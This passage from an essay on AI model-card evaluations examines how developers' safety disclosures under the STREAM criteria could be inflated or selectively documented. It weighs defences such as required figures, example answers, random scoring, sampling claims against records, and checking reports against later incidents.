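The simplest defence is to require numbers and test conditions. If a criterion requires the number of experts from each source, "through our professional networks" no longer earns full credit. Developers then have to keep better records, and raters have more details to check. But some numbers are easy to inflate. In STREAM's example of good reporting on safeguards, the developer tried 47 jailbreaking techniques and spent 240 hours developing ways around the safeguards. Those figures are helpful, but a developer could count ten minor variations of one technique as ten techniques. Requiring the success rate of the strongest attack as well would be better, although some developers might consider that too sensitive to publish.

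Example answers show developers and raters what a useful disclosure looks like. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one for every STREAM criterion. In the example on recruitment, the developer says it found 15 experts through an existing network, referrals and direct approaches to researchers, and that 13 of them were based in the United States. The edited virology passage gives much less detail. The examples take time to write and need updating as tests change. Developers can also copy their style without the substance. Raters still have to decide how much less a card can disclose and still meet the standard, because McCaslin and colleagues say their examples often contain more than it requires.

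Scoring every evaluation stops one good write-up from hiding several bad ones, but it takes raters much more work. For multiple-choice tests with no human comparison, raters apply 14 STREAM criteria to each test and can apply another five once per card. Each rater would therefore make 145 judgments for a card with ten such tests, compared with 19 for a card with one. A tracker with little money could instead score three tests chosen at random after the card comes out, so that the developer would not know in advance which ones to document well.

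None of these defences would reveal a false statement. To find one, someone has to check a sample of claims against the developer's records. If five of a card's 100 checkable claims are false, a checker who picks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim, and one who picks 30 has about an 84% chance. A few claims, such as the number of questions in a public benchmark, need only a web search. Most others require staff who understand the tests and access that the developer grants or a law compels. The developer also has to spend time finding the records. Sampling would not help with the edited passage, because the added statements could all be true.

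Finally, graders can compare reports with what happens later. The Future of Life Institute's panel did this with whistleblowing and found that the record of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. This is the only defence that tests conduct directly, but it is slow and the evidence is uneven. Some of the cases the panel considered are allegations, and a company with no known incidents may be safe, lucky or secretive. Graders also risk punishing companies that report their own failures. They could limit this by deducting marks for a claim that an incident proved wrong, but not for disclosing the incident.

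Checking promises that should have a public result takes much less work. When a developer has committed to publishing test results with each major model, a grader can record on release day whether they were published, which would have taken a few minutes for Grok 4.
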